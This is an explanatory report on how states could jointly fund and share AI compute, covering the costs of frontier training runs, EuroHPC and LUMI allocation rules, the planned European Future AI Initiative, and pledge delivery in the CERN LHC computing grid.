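# Multinational AI compute facilities: partner contributions, free-riding and bargaining leverage

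## What is a multinational AI compute facility, and who wants one?

A multinational AI compute facility is computing infrastructure for artificial intelligence that several states fund, supply or govern together, at one site or several. Its partners are the states, or bodies such as the European Union (EU), that contribute to it and hold rights in it. Most of the interest comes from countries that have good universities and some computing of their own, but far less than the United States or China. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states built together because accelerators had become too expensive for each to build alone. Europe already shares supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries. But a shared project to build the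 most advanced models would have no direct precedent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists who favour such a project.

### Compute, and what it costs

Compute is the processing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. It is often measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, can supply at most about 210 million GPU-hours a year. The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip, so a partner that pledges ten million GPU-hours without naming the chip hasn't specified how much computation it will provide. To compare chips, analysts convert to "H100-equivalents", dividing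 a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this measure but cautions that it leaves out memory and software, which also affect a chip's performance.

Training is the stage in which a model learns its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do, but the cost of running it, called inference, rises with each user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion post to the Blueprint on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Most of the appeal of pooling comes from sharing the fixed cost of training. If ten countries split a $6 billion training run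 equally, each pays $600 million and can have the whole model at the end. Inference offers no such saving because each country's cost depends on how much it uses the model.

Abecassis and colleagues project that the fixed cost of a leading training run will reach $6.6 billion in 2028. They start from an estimated $480 million for training Grok-4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and assume that costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they did from 2016 to 2024. The estimate includes hardware and electricity but not salaries. By their projection, the cost of the chip cluster needed for such a run rises from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion between 2025 and 2028. These figures are extrapolations, and they repeat a warning about their reliability. They also note that the head of the AI company Anthropic expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times their own figure for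 that year. A single run is only part of the expense, since a developer that wants to stay near the front must also pay for failed experiments and the next generation.

### Who has the compute now

The newest country figures come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Based on customs records, it puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data second-hand, puts the US share of new compute at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

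Advocates of a shared facility mostly cite an older count of computing clusters, which gives similar proportions. Epoch AI located about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025, and the Blueprint adds 5% for the EU. The Blueprint shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together. These totals are less reliable than the proportions, because the cluster count evidently misses most of the compute that exists. ChinaTalk reports two separate estimates for China that both came out near 2.8 million, about twelve times the Blueprint's number, though it vouches for that figure only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch's work on chip smuggling implies roughly 2 million for China through 2025.

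*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because many operators rent out capacity remotely. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Oxford researchers' finding that only 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI development needs. Most states have no suitable machines to lend, so they could join a multinational facility only by contributing money, data or people.

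### Three designs

Partners could build one jointly owned campus. Chips that are close together exchange data quickly, which matters when thousands of them work on a single training run. One site is also easier to guard and inspect. However, the partners would have to pay a large sum up front, and the host country would have physical control of everybody's investment.

Members could instead keep their national machines and reserve time on them for joint work. The Blueprint partly favours this approach, with a few core sites linked to computing spread among the members. It cites a collaboration between GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only what the model has learned, so sensitive records don't have to be sent abroad. However, training this way can be slower. Haydn Belfield (2024),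 in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train with federated learning. If that ratio held for large models (one small experiment can't show that it does), 100 pledged GPU-hours would do the work of 43 to 59 on a single campus. This slowdown applies to single large runs that span several sites. Fine-tuning or testing a finished model can happen at one site with no link to the others.

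Partners could instead pool money and buy computing time from private operators. This is the quickest route because they have nothing to build, and depending on the contract, they may lose little by leaving. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to begin but argue against relying on it, because a foreign operator might read the partners' data, tamper with their models or cut them off in a political dispute. The seller would probably be one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, or a smaller firm with much less to offer.

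The designs call for different kinds of pledge. To define some terms, suppose four households in a block of flats share a washing machine in the basement. Three pay cash, and the fourth, a plumber, installs it for free. The plumber's share is an in-kind contribution, meaning one made in goods, time or labour instead of money. An hour of washing is rival, because one household's use takes it away from the others. It is also excludable, because the others can lock the basement door on a household that has not paid. A light they put up over the street entrance is neither rival nor excludable, because it shines on everyone who walks past and nobody can switch it off for one neighbour alone. A household free-rides if it enjoys the shared benefit while contributing less than its share of the cost. Each household also has an outside option, the best it could do without the arrangement, which might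 be a launderette or a machine of its own.

GPU-hours used by one partner are unavailable to the others, and the facility can deny access to anyone who doesn't contribute. Model weights are a mixed case because a second user takes nothing from the first, but the partners can withhold the weights as long as nobody publishes or steals them. Published research on making models safe is closer to a public good, since people can use it without contributing and without leaving less for others.

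### Three proposals, and what they ask of partners

The Blueprint addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and infrastructure but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. Members would contribute funding, compute, data or talent in agreed amounts, and their access and licensing rights would grow with their contributions. Abecassis and colleagues also allow for some licences shared by all members. They set no total budget, but they mention tens of billions for infrastructure and count more than €20 billion in existing EU commitments, including the planned AI gigafactories, as a base. The rule linking rights to contributions appears in a note, without a formula. Someone would have to decide how many GPU-hours equal a hospital dataset or a team of engineers, and each partner would prefer a rate that favours what it already has.

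The Blueprint does not address missed pledges. Scaling access to contributions could act as a penalty of sorts, since a partner that delivered less would receive less, but only if somebody measures deliveries. If access depends on what partners promised at the founding, a partner could promise a lot, deliver little and still receive the access it was promised.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that a European facility would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. About €25 billion of that would go to data centres, enough for around 310,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at the report's rate of €400 million to buy and connect some 5,000. The facility would be large by European standards, but its budget of €10–12 billion a year is far less than the $670 billion or so that the biggest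 American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

The money would come from the EU budget, member governments and private firms, most of it committed in advance. Host countries could finance their own infrastructure, and companies could contribute staff or data to particular research programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. Founding members would include EU states and trusted outsiders such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and in return get votes and access to the most sensitive work. The Centre for Future Generations' proposal covers discipline in more detail than the other two: a member could lose its vote, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. The Centre lists unauthorised technology transfer and deliberate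 obstruction as serious breaches but not missed payments, though "obstruction" could perhaps be stretched to cover them. This omission matters because the first round of funding would run out after three years and the Centre puts the average life of an AI chip at four, so the partners would soon have to pay for replacements. As a remedy, the Centre points to the original CERN, where it says member states commit for at least seven years.

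Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States, with American allies and leading technology companies as members. It would buy the newest chips, build very large clusters and train frontier models. He expects that a leading training run around 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies would share the cost, but he also wants much from them besides money and compute. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold parts of the chip supply chain, the UK and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap power. His model is the F-35 combat aircraft programme, which placed partners in three tiers according to how much they paid. A partner's tier determined its access to technology, its right to bid for subcontracts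 and its place in the queue for aircraft.

The clusters would be in the United States, and the US government would most likely make the decisions after consulting its partners. Partners could withdraw, but Belfield sets no penalty for one that stays and delivers late or delivers only half of what it promised. He compares private, national and allied projects and ranks the allied one as the least feasible.

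### The case for doing without

Instead of joining a multinational facility, a middle-sized country could buy access to closed models, back a domestic company, or download models whose developers publish the weights. If it downloads a model, it pays nothing towards training and pays only for inference, which it would have to buy anyway. Abecassis and colleagues reject this last option but grant that it may be adequate for many commercial uses. Their estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from about three months on certain capabilities to more than six months overall.

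The Blueprint reports two facts that strengthen the case. A shared facility would run on chips sold mostly by American companies, so it would reduce dependence on the United States without ending it. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also got fairly close to the frontier for much less money. The memo cites them to encourage a partnership, but since each is a single company, one could as easily conclude that a country can get close without 15 partners and a treaty.

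Against this, Abecassis and colleagues argue that open models come with licences that can rule out military or commercial uses, that governments will stop the release of the most capable models once these look dangerous, and that a country always a step behind loses productivity. The licence argument is weaker for weights that a country already holds, since a licence is a legal limit and the developer cannot delete a copy in a ministry's data centre. It is much stronger for closed models, where the provider can end the service. The prediction about future releases matters most. If the best open models keep arriving a few months behind the best closed ones, most civilian users can manage without a facility, but if governments do stop these releases, relying on open models will become a worse alternative every year.

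Partners would also judge that risk differently. A health service can probably wait six months for a better model. A defence ministry may be unwilling to wait if it expects an adversary to have the better model, and would pay more to avoid the delay.

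## How do Europe's shared AI computers divide cost and computing time?

The three proposals tie access to contributions but give no formula. Europe's shared supercomputers already use a simple one, in which a country that pays for 5% of a machine gets roughly 5% of its computing time. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys these machines with the countries that host them. Seven European states now want to pool public computing for a research laboratory. The laboratory would divide the computing time among its own projects, so a country would not automatically get back the hours it contributed.

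### How EuroHPC pays for a machine

EuroHPC's members are the EU, participating countries from inside and outside the EU, and a few industry associations. It operates under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which replaced a 2018 regulation. A 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC to buy and run supercomputers built for AI and to serve start-ups and other companies as well as universities, according to Hettinga's *Europe launches ‘AI Factories’*. The EU calls these installations AI factories. EuroHPC is also running a tender for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", according to Avcioglu's *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

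A national computing centre first offers to house a machine, either for its own country or for a group of countries that will share the cost. If EuroHPC accepts the offer, the partners order the machine. For the largest machines, the EU pays up to half the cost and the hosting countries pay the rest. EuroHPC owns the machine, and the computing centre runs it. The EU and the countries divide the machine's computing time in proportion to what they paid.

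The EU's share can be smaller for less powerful supercomputers. While the 2021 regulation was under negotiation, the Commission proposed to cover 35% of the purchase price of mid-range machines. Members of the European Parliament wanted up to 50%, plus up to half of the running costs, according to the legislative tracker Parltrack. They also wanted money from EU regional and recovery funds to count as the participating state's own contribution. Under such a rule, a government could meet part of its national share with money from the EU budget, so its recorded contribution would overstate what its own taxpayers gave up. The country would still give up other uses of that EU money, such as building a railway or a hospital.

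A state that commits more to a EuroHPC machine gets more votes on decisions about it, as well as more time on it. Under the rules as adopted in 2021, the EU holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, so the states cannot outvote it. For decisions about a particular machine, the states paying for it divide the other half according to what they have committed.

### From payment to hours: LUMI

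LUMI is a EuroHPC supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. LUMI lists eleven host countries: Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Czech Republic. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, half of the machine's resources belong to EuroHPC and half to these countries, each with a share based on its contribution to the funding.

EuroHPC gets half of LUMI's GPU-hours, and the consortium countries get the other half. Researchers apply for EuroHPC's hours, and other scientists review their proposals. Up to a fifth of EuroHPC's hours can go to industry and small firms. A country that paid for a tenth of the consortium's half would receive 5% of LUMI's total hours, which it could distribute under its own policy. The countries treat these hours as an extension of their national computers, according to Lappalainen's *LUMI for Business*,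 a presentation for companies.

The contract for LUMI-AI, the machine that will eventually replace LUMI, is worth €387.8 million and covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. CSC, the Finnish computing centre that will house the machine, expects delivery in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC pays half of the cost, and Finland, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland share the other €193.9 million.

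Norway is contributing €20.4 million, according to *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers. If the whole payment counts towards the contract, Norway is covering 10.5% of the consortium's half and 5.3% of the machine's cost. Under LUMI's rule, it would get 5.3% of the computing time, equivalent to the entire machine for 19 days a year. The other five countries would pay about €34.7 million each on average, so Norway is one of the smaller contributors.

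Norway's percentage depends on which costs the partners count. Sigma2 puts the budget for the whole LUMI AI Factory at more than €612 million, at least €224 million more than the machine contract. Norway's payment is only 3.3% of that budget, which would equal 12 days of computing time a year. The machine contract is probably the right basis, since Sigma2's *A new chapter with LUMI-AI* describes the payment as an investment in hardware. But if time shares depended only on the machine's price, a partner that supplied training courses or support staff would get no hours for them.

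Norway seems to be getting a good deal. According to Sigma2, its share of LUMI-AI will provide more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, currently Norway's most powerful supercomputer. Some of that advantage comes from newer chips, because LUMI-AI will be delivered in late 2027 and Olivia is already running. A fairer comparison would be with the machine Norway could buy on its own for €20.4 million in the same year. The contributions are budgeted and contracted sums, so they do not show whether each country has paid.

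### What underpaying costs a country

Tying each country's computing time to its payment prevents the simplest form of free-riding, which is paying less for the same amount of time. Suppose a GPU-hour on a shared machine costs €2 and a country pays €10 million less than it had planned. Its national share shrinks by five million GPU-hours. If it still wants those hours, it must buy them elsewhere, and it saves money only if another supplier charges less than €2. The other countries keep all of their own hours.

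If the EU matches the countries' payments euro for euro, a cut of €10 million by one country also removes €10 million of EU money and another five million GPU-hours, which would have been open to applicants from all over Europe. If the country's researchers usually win 4% of those hours, they lose 200,000 hours and researchers elsewhere lose 4.8 million. A government that looks only at its own costs and benefits will ignore the loss to researchers elsewhere, so it may pay less than would be best for Europe as a whole.

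EU matching is less generous to the hosting countries than it sounds, because the EU doubles their money but takes half of the machine's time. A national euro therefore buys about as many guaranteed hours as it would without the match. The countries do gain a bigger machine, perhaps at a lower price per hour, and the chance to compete for the EU's hours.

Users in any EU member state, and in countries associated with the EU's research programme, can apply for time on EuroHPC's part of LUMI, according to IT4Innovations' *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*. A country can therefore stay out of the consortium, save the extra national payment and still let its scientists apply, although it helps fund EuroHPC's part if it pays into the EU budget. However, it cannot be sure of getting any hours or direct them to its own priorities. That might not matter much to a government whose researchers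 need the machine only occasionally, but one that wanted to train a model in its national language by a certain date would have a much stronger reason to join.

Under proportional shares, partners also pay nothing extra for access to a larger machine. If the operators allowed it, a country with 1% of LUMI-AI's time could use the entire machine for about three and a half days a year. The same money might buy it a separate machine perhaps a hundredth of the size, on which a job that takes three and a half days on LUMI-AI would take about a year, assuming it fitted into memory. The small partner gets this benefit because the others have paid for the other 99%. A country with 5% could use the entire machine for longer, but the machine would be no larger, so access to it is a good reason to join but a weak reason to pay for more than a small share.

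The rule also doesn't make up for a missing payment. If the partners have signed a fixed-price contract and one fails to pay, they can give its hours to someone else, but they still owe the manufacturer the full price. Another partner that wants the extra hours at cost can take over both the hours and the bill. If none does, the remaining partners must pay for capacity they had not planned to buy. Losing its hours may then not deter a country that has cut its budget and no longer wants them.

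A country can also wait to join until it knows the machine works. The Netherlands became LUMI's eleventh member, with its own national share, and IT4Innovations announced the Dutch entry when the machine was fully operational. The founders had to commit money before they knew it would work, and they would need compensation for that risk, perhaps through a higher price for those who join later. A newcomer that pays the same price per hour as the founders avoids the risk without compensating them. Waiting also has a disadvantage, since AI chips lose value quickly and the newcomer buys into an older machine.

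Countries can also leave between one machine and the next. Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland are in the LUMI consortium but are not among the six countries paying for LUMI-AI. They may have had good reasons, such as plans for machines elsewhere, but the remaining partners can't count on every country that supported one machine to support its replacement.

### The European Future AI Initiative

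France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the support of the European Commission. EFAI will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory, according to the French presidency's statement that day, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The founders want to fund research that needs more resources than a university team has but is too far from a commercial product to attract most investors.

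The laboratory would work on models of the physical world, new machine learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. A model of the physical world might predict how a scene will change after a robot moves an object. The laboratory's management will choose the first programmes. EFAI says it aims to go beyond today's large language models, according to Super Express's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, so its computing needs may differ from those of a company that trains the largest chatbots.

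The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to the news site Libnanews. Private partners account for €800 million of that over five years. The founding partners include AMD, an American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Super Express puts the private contribution at more than €800 million and attributes all of it to these two companies. The founding partners will contribute a mix of money, computing time and engineering help, but they have not announced how much each will give or how much the laboratory will receive in cash.

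The cash portion matters because the laboratory will need to pay salaries. A company that contributes its own chips or cloud service may also value them at the list price, even though supplying them costs the company less. An in-kind contribution recorded at €100 million might then be worth much less to a laboratory that would rather have bought something else. EFAI's partners could settle this by publishing quantities, such as the number and type of processors and the hours provided, alongside the euro figure.

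The seven states, for their part, are considering 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. They would reserve the time on public machines, which spares them from building a new data centre for the laboratory. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 100 million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 processors running without a break. If the machines stood idle or under repair for 15% of the time, the laboratory would need about 13,400. Either number is large for a university group. It is modest beside the machines that Europe has built or plans to build:

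| Computing | AI processors |
|---|---|
| EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year, used evenly | about 11,400 |
| Jupiter, in Germany | 24,000 |
| Europe's most advanced AI factories | up to 25,000 each |
| Smaller planned gigafactories | 25,000–75,000 each |
| Larger planned gigafactories | 40,000–100,000 each |

EFAI's hours would equal a little under half of Jupiter's yearly capacity, or all of Jupiter for about 174 days. The figure for AI factories comes from an EU document in the files of the French Assemblée nationale, according to which 25,000 advanced processors are enough only for mid-range models. The gigafactory figures come from E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. These counts ignore differences in chip speed, but unless EFAI's chips are much faster than those in the AI factories, 11,400 of them won't be enough to train a frontier model. EFAI's founders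 have not said they intend to train one.

The value of the public computing hours depends heavily on the type of chip. The Centre for Future Generations' figures imply that buying and connecting one GB200 chip costs €80,000. Over a four-year life, that is about €2.30 an hour before electricity and staff, counting each GB200 as one processor. At that rate, EFAI's 500 million hours over five years would be worth about €1.1 billion, more than the private partners have promised. The announced total, however, exceeds the private contribution by only about €200 million, or somewhat more. If that difference represents the public computing, the founders have valued a GPU-hour at around 40 cents. They may be assuming older chips, or counting only the computing they expect to secure. The total might also exclude the hours, since the states are only considering providing them.

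Both the sites and the number of hours will matter. If each of the seven states gave an equal share from its own machine, each would reserve about 1,600 processors on average. The laboratory could then run seven separate experiments, but one large run across all the sites might waste around half of the computing, judging by the small federated-learning experiment that Belfield cites. A state could instead give its hours in a block, with thousands of processors at one site for a few weeks. This would suit a large experiment much better, but it would keep the country's other researchers off the machine during that time. The founders have announced neither the sites nor how many hours each state would provide.

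### Who would pay for EFAI's hours, and who would benefit

EFAI would separate the public computing from the research. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint digital projects between EU countries. Each country must approve joining under its own national procedures, and the consortium would be open to others. The consortium would own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, is to help choose the management, set the first research directions and write the rules for allocating the public resources.

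On LUMI, a country that gives less gets fewer hours for its own researchers. In EFAI the hours would go to the laboratory's projects, and the founders have not announced any rule that returns them to countries in proportion to what they gave. If Luxembourg contributed one million hours and Germany 30 million, and the laboratory chose projects on merit alone, a researcher in Luxembourg would have the same chance as an equally good one in Germany. Each government could then save hours for its own universities and rely on the other six to supply the laboratory. Choosing on merit makes scientific sense, because the best experiment may need more hours than its home country gave. The founders could keep that principle and still discourage small contributions, for instance by tying consortium votes to hours delivered.

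How much a founder gives up by contributing hours also depends on where they come from. The consortium is supposed to combine the states' own capacity with capacity made available at European level, and the Commission has offered to ease the allocation of the computing, according to Libnanews. Finland and Poland, for example, are both partners in LUMI-AI. If they gave EFAI hours from their national shares of that machine, their own researchers would have fewer. If the hours came from EuroHPC's half instead, applicants throughout Europe would have fewer, including those in the 20 EU countries that have not joined EFAI. The laboratory would get the same computing either way, but in the second case the founders would be contributing hours that the whole EU had paid for, so a figure of 100 million hours a year would be weak evidence of their own generosity.

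The founders have not settled how the laboratory will license its findings, models or model weights. They favour open science and also hope that some of the research will lead to new companies. If the laboratory publishes everything, universities and firms in countries that contributed nothing can use the results on the same terms as those in the founding states, which would be good for science but weaken the case for contributing. If it reserves the weights for members, governments have more reason to join, but fewer researchers can check or build on the work. It could also publish its papers at once and hold back the weights for a year or two, which would give members a head start without closing the research permanently.

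The organisers plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027 and to announce further contributors then. By that time they intend to have chosen the management, set up the consortium and the laboratory, and reserved the computing time. A government that waits until then will know much more about what it is joining, and will lose little unless the founders keep some benefit for those who committed computing hours at the start.

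## Do partners deliver the computing they pledge?

EFAI does not open until 2027, so nobody can yet say whether its seven states will deliver the hours they are considering. Particle physics has a much longer record. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) stores and processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator. CERN supplies part of the computing, and funding agencies elsewhere pledge the rest. In 2023 the grid had 165 sites in 42 countries, with over a million processor cores and more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage (WLCG, 2023).

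A WLCG pledge resembles EFAI's plan more than EuroHPC's rule. EuroHPC gives a country roughly the share of hours it paid for, whereas a WLCG agency gives its computing to an experiment, where physicists from many countries share it. WLCG partners have mostly delivered the processing they pledged, and often much more, though storage has been tighter.

### The yearly cycle

The teams running four large experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, request processing capacity and disk and tape storage. A scrutiny group of scientists from several countries reviews the requests. In spring 2024, for example, the group examined what the experiments had used in 2023 and what the teams wanted for 2025 (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2024). The group advises a review board on which every funding agency has a vote.

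The scrutiny group confirms requests in the spring because buying machines on this scale takes about a year (Bird, *WLCG Resources*, 2017). The agencies confirm their pledges in the autumn. A pledge is only two or three numbers per experiment, valid from 1 April to 31 March (WLCG, *Resource Pledging Process*, 2018). Agencies had until 14 September 2026 to enter their 2027 pledges in a database, and WLCG's *Sample MoU* page links to the published list.

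In 2026 the review board halved the increases in disk space for CMS and ALICE, according to the June minutes of WLCG's management board. So even when partners deliver everything in an approved request, an experiment may still get less than it asked for.

The pledging cycle originally covered the next three to five years. Bird called this impractical because the experiments could not foresee their needs and most agencies did not know their budgets or would not discuss them. Agencies now pledge computing for one year, shortly before that year begins, when they have a fair idea of what they can afford. EFAI's states are considering a five-year pledge, which is much harder to make honestly.

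### What the agreement binds partners to

The partners sign a memorandum of understanding with CERN. An early draft, the LCG Collaboration's *Memorandum of Understanding for Collaboration in the Deployment and Exploitation* (2004), states that it is not legally binding. Computing centres promise their "best efforts" within the limits of their funding. Under the draft, a centre that delivers too little isn't fined and doesn't lose its vote or its scientists' access to the data. The collaboration deals with any default first, followed by the review board if necessary.

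The final agreement may differ in detail, but its procedure for a shortfall, which Bird quotes, is similar. If the pledges do not cover the approved requests, the board asks for more. If that fails, a scientific committee can make the experiments scale down their requests or rank them. This affects all the physicists who work on the experiments, including those from countries that contributed their full share.

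The draft is stricter about withdrawal and storage. An agency must give twelve months' notice and negotiate "reasonable compensation" before leaving. A centre cannot reduce its pledged storage until it has arranged to move the data elsewhere, and one that leaves must keep its data accessible for at least another year. It makes sense to have stricter rules for storage than for processors, because a storage shortfall can mean lost data rather than just a delayed calculation.

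Serbia's case shows how mild the pressure on a partner can be. CERN's *Serbia joins Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* reports that Serbian ministers signed the memorandum. Serbia also proposed to run a Tier-1 centre, one of the large centres that keep raw data permanently, for CMS. The WLCG minutes of June 2026 describe its position as unclear. Serbia had sent a written report but did not attend the oversight board's meeting, and nobody had reported any contact between Serbia and CMS since the previous meeting. The response was a request for closer contact, a new schedule and a full report next time. At the same meeting, the board fully endorsed a Romanian Tier-1 centre, which was to enter its pledges that September.

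Tougher rules would be hard to introduce. Jones (2022), in *WLCG MoU Annexes*, calls the memorandum almost "sacred text" because the parties would have to sign again if its main body changed. The annexes are easier to update. WLCG now has a task force on planning and pledging and has scheduled the group's draft report for the review board's October 2026 meeting.

### What partners have delivered

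For 2017 the partners, including CERN, pledged 395 petabytes of disk (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), 590 petabytes of tape and 5.2 million units of processing on a scale called HS06. Bird estimated that the processing pledge would take more than 500,000 cores if the partners bought them all that year. Some of the equipment was late in May, and he expected the full amount by June, two months into the pledge year.

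The grid has since grown a lot. The experiments used an average of 13.9 million HS06 units throughout 2023, the work of about 1.5 million cores (Sinervo, 2024, *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group Report*). This was well above the pledges. Campana (2024) put the capacity beyond pledges at WLCG sites at more than 40%, excluding supercomputers and the experiments' own machines. Delivery fell in the winter of 2022–23 because of the energy crisis, then recovered. In a presentation, the Spanish research centre CIEMAT put storage at about 1.4 exabytes of disk and 2.9 exabytes of tape.

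A 40% surplus may reflect cautious pledges as well as generous partners. An agency that expects to have 140 units available can pledge 100 to avoid falling short. The American sites that serve ATLAS seem to plan this way. *Facility Priorities During LS3* (Luehring and De, 2026) lists factors of 2.2 for processing and 1.2 for storage under the heading of meeting the pledge, apparently meaning multiples of the pledged amount. Extra processing is easier to offer than extra storage because a site can lend idle cores overnight and take them back in the morning, but can't easily reclaim a disk once an experiment has filled it.

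The margins are much thinner for the American group that supports ALICE. ALICE sets its obligation by a headcount that excludes CERN's staff. The United States had 44 of the 535 people in that count for 2026, or 8.2%, so it owed 8.2% of the processing and disk that ALICE needed. Chakaberia (2026), in *ALICE-USA Computing Project PEAP 2026 Overview*, set out the plan (kHS23 is a thousand units on the newer HS23 scale):

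| American contribution to ALICE | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing owed (kHS23) | 116.8 | 125.8 | 115.2 |
| Group's own processors (kHS23) | 108 | 106 | 114 |
| Spare capacity borrowed elsewhere (kHS23) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Own processors as a share of what it owes | 92% | 84% | 99% |
| Disk owed (petabytes) | 12.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Disk planned (petabytes) | 13.7 | 15.2 | 16.7 |

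The American group in ALICE meets its processing obligation only with borrowed capacity. That obligation falls in 2027 because the group's headcount is due to drop to 39, even though ALICE will need more computing. A partner can therefore contribute less without breaking its pledge.

The group received almost no hardware money in 2025, and then demand from the AI industry drove up prices. Chakaberia reports that the price of one type of server doubled in about a year. If the group cannot buy the disks it planned for 2026, it will have at most 13.65 petabytes, 7% less than it owes. If it also retires old disks as planned, it will be 17% short.

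Storage is the grid's persistent weak spot. According to CIEMAT, Spanish physicists had been getting about 15% more capacity a year for constant funding because hardware kept getting cheaper. Constant funding no longer buys that growth. IN2P3 (2026), in a French summary of a 2026 conference on physics computing, reports an "existential threat" to the grid's flat budgets. Processors should be all right because most sites bought them the year before, but the storage situation is critical. In June 2026 the scientific committee asked, in draft recommendations, for concrete measures to narrow the gaps between what the experiments need, what partners pledge and what they install.

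### Making unlike machines comparable

Processor cores, like GPUs, vary in how much computing they do in an hour. Chakaberia's inventory of the machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee lists their age, core count and measured performance. Cores bought in 2022 score 15.7 units each, a third more than the 11.8 for cores bought in 2015, but cores bought in 2023 score only 12.6. Machines therefore have to be tested, because the year of purchase is not a reliable guide to their performance.

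The WLCG used HS06 for this from 2009. HS06's test programs came from a general-purpose commercial suite released in 2006, and they resembled the experiments' software less and less over time. In 2023 the WLCG began to replace HS06 with HEPscore, whose unit is HS23. HEPscore runs samples of the experiments' own software, such as programs that simulate collisions or reconstruct particle paths, and combines their speeds into one score. Its designers matched the two scales on a reference server so that old pledges would remain comparable with new ones.

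The score still depends on how a site runs the test. Chakaberia warns that the figure for his group's machines at Berkeley is too high because it predates tests on whole servers. A core usually runs faster when the other cores on its server are idle, because they all share the same memory.

Counting what a site has delivered is harder than scoring its machines. Wenaus and Costanzo (2018), in *Resource pledging process*, complained on behalf of ATLAS that the experiment could not rely on the database for installed capacity and depended on the goodwill of sites and agencies to learn what would arrive and when. ALICE-USA (2026) found that one accounting system recorded 13.6 million hours of processing for March 2025 and another recorded 36.5 million. The two agreed within 5% on Oak Ridge, so nearly all of the discrepancy came from Berkeley. In Finland, the Helsinki Institute of Physics (2026)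 notes that supercomputers used for CMS do not report their usage correctly. Centres also differ in what they count. The scrutiny group, C-RSG (2023), reports that some include the disk space that feeds their tape systems in their pledge and others leave it out.

### What a unit for AI processors would have to measure

A single score works fairly well in particle physics because a computer can process each collision separately. A hundred slow cores in Finland and a thousand fast ones in Tennessee can process different collisions without exchanging data, so their scores can be added together. Training a large AI model is different because the chips have to combine their results after every step.

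A unit for AI computing would start with speed, measured on a real training job because chips seldom reach the peak speed their makers advertise. Memory also matters. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes just to store them, so it fits on one chip with 192 gigabytes but not on one with 80. Training the model takes several times as much memory. A partner offering the 80-gigabyte chips would have to spread the model over more of them, and the chips would spend some of their time passing data to each other.

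The links between chips are part of the contribution, because slow links delay the whole run. Continuous availability also matters, because a job loses time whenever it has to reload and restart. If a partner lends its machines for eight hours each night and restarting takes an hour, the laboratory loses an eighth of the time. With the same machines for an unbroken month, it would lose almost nothing.

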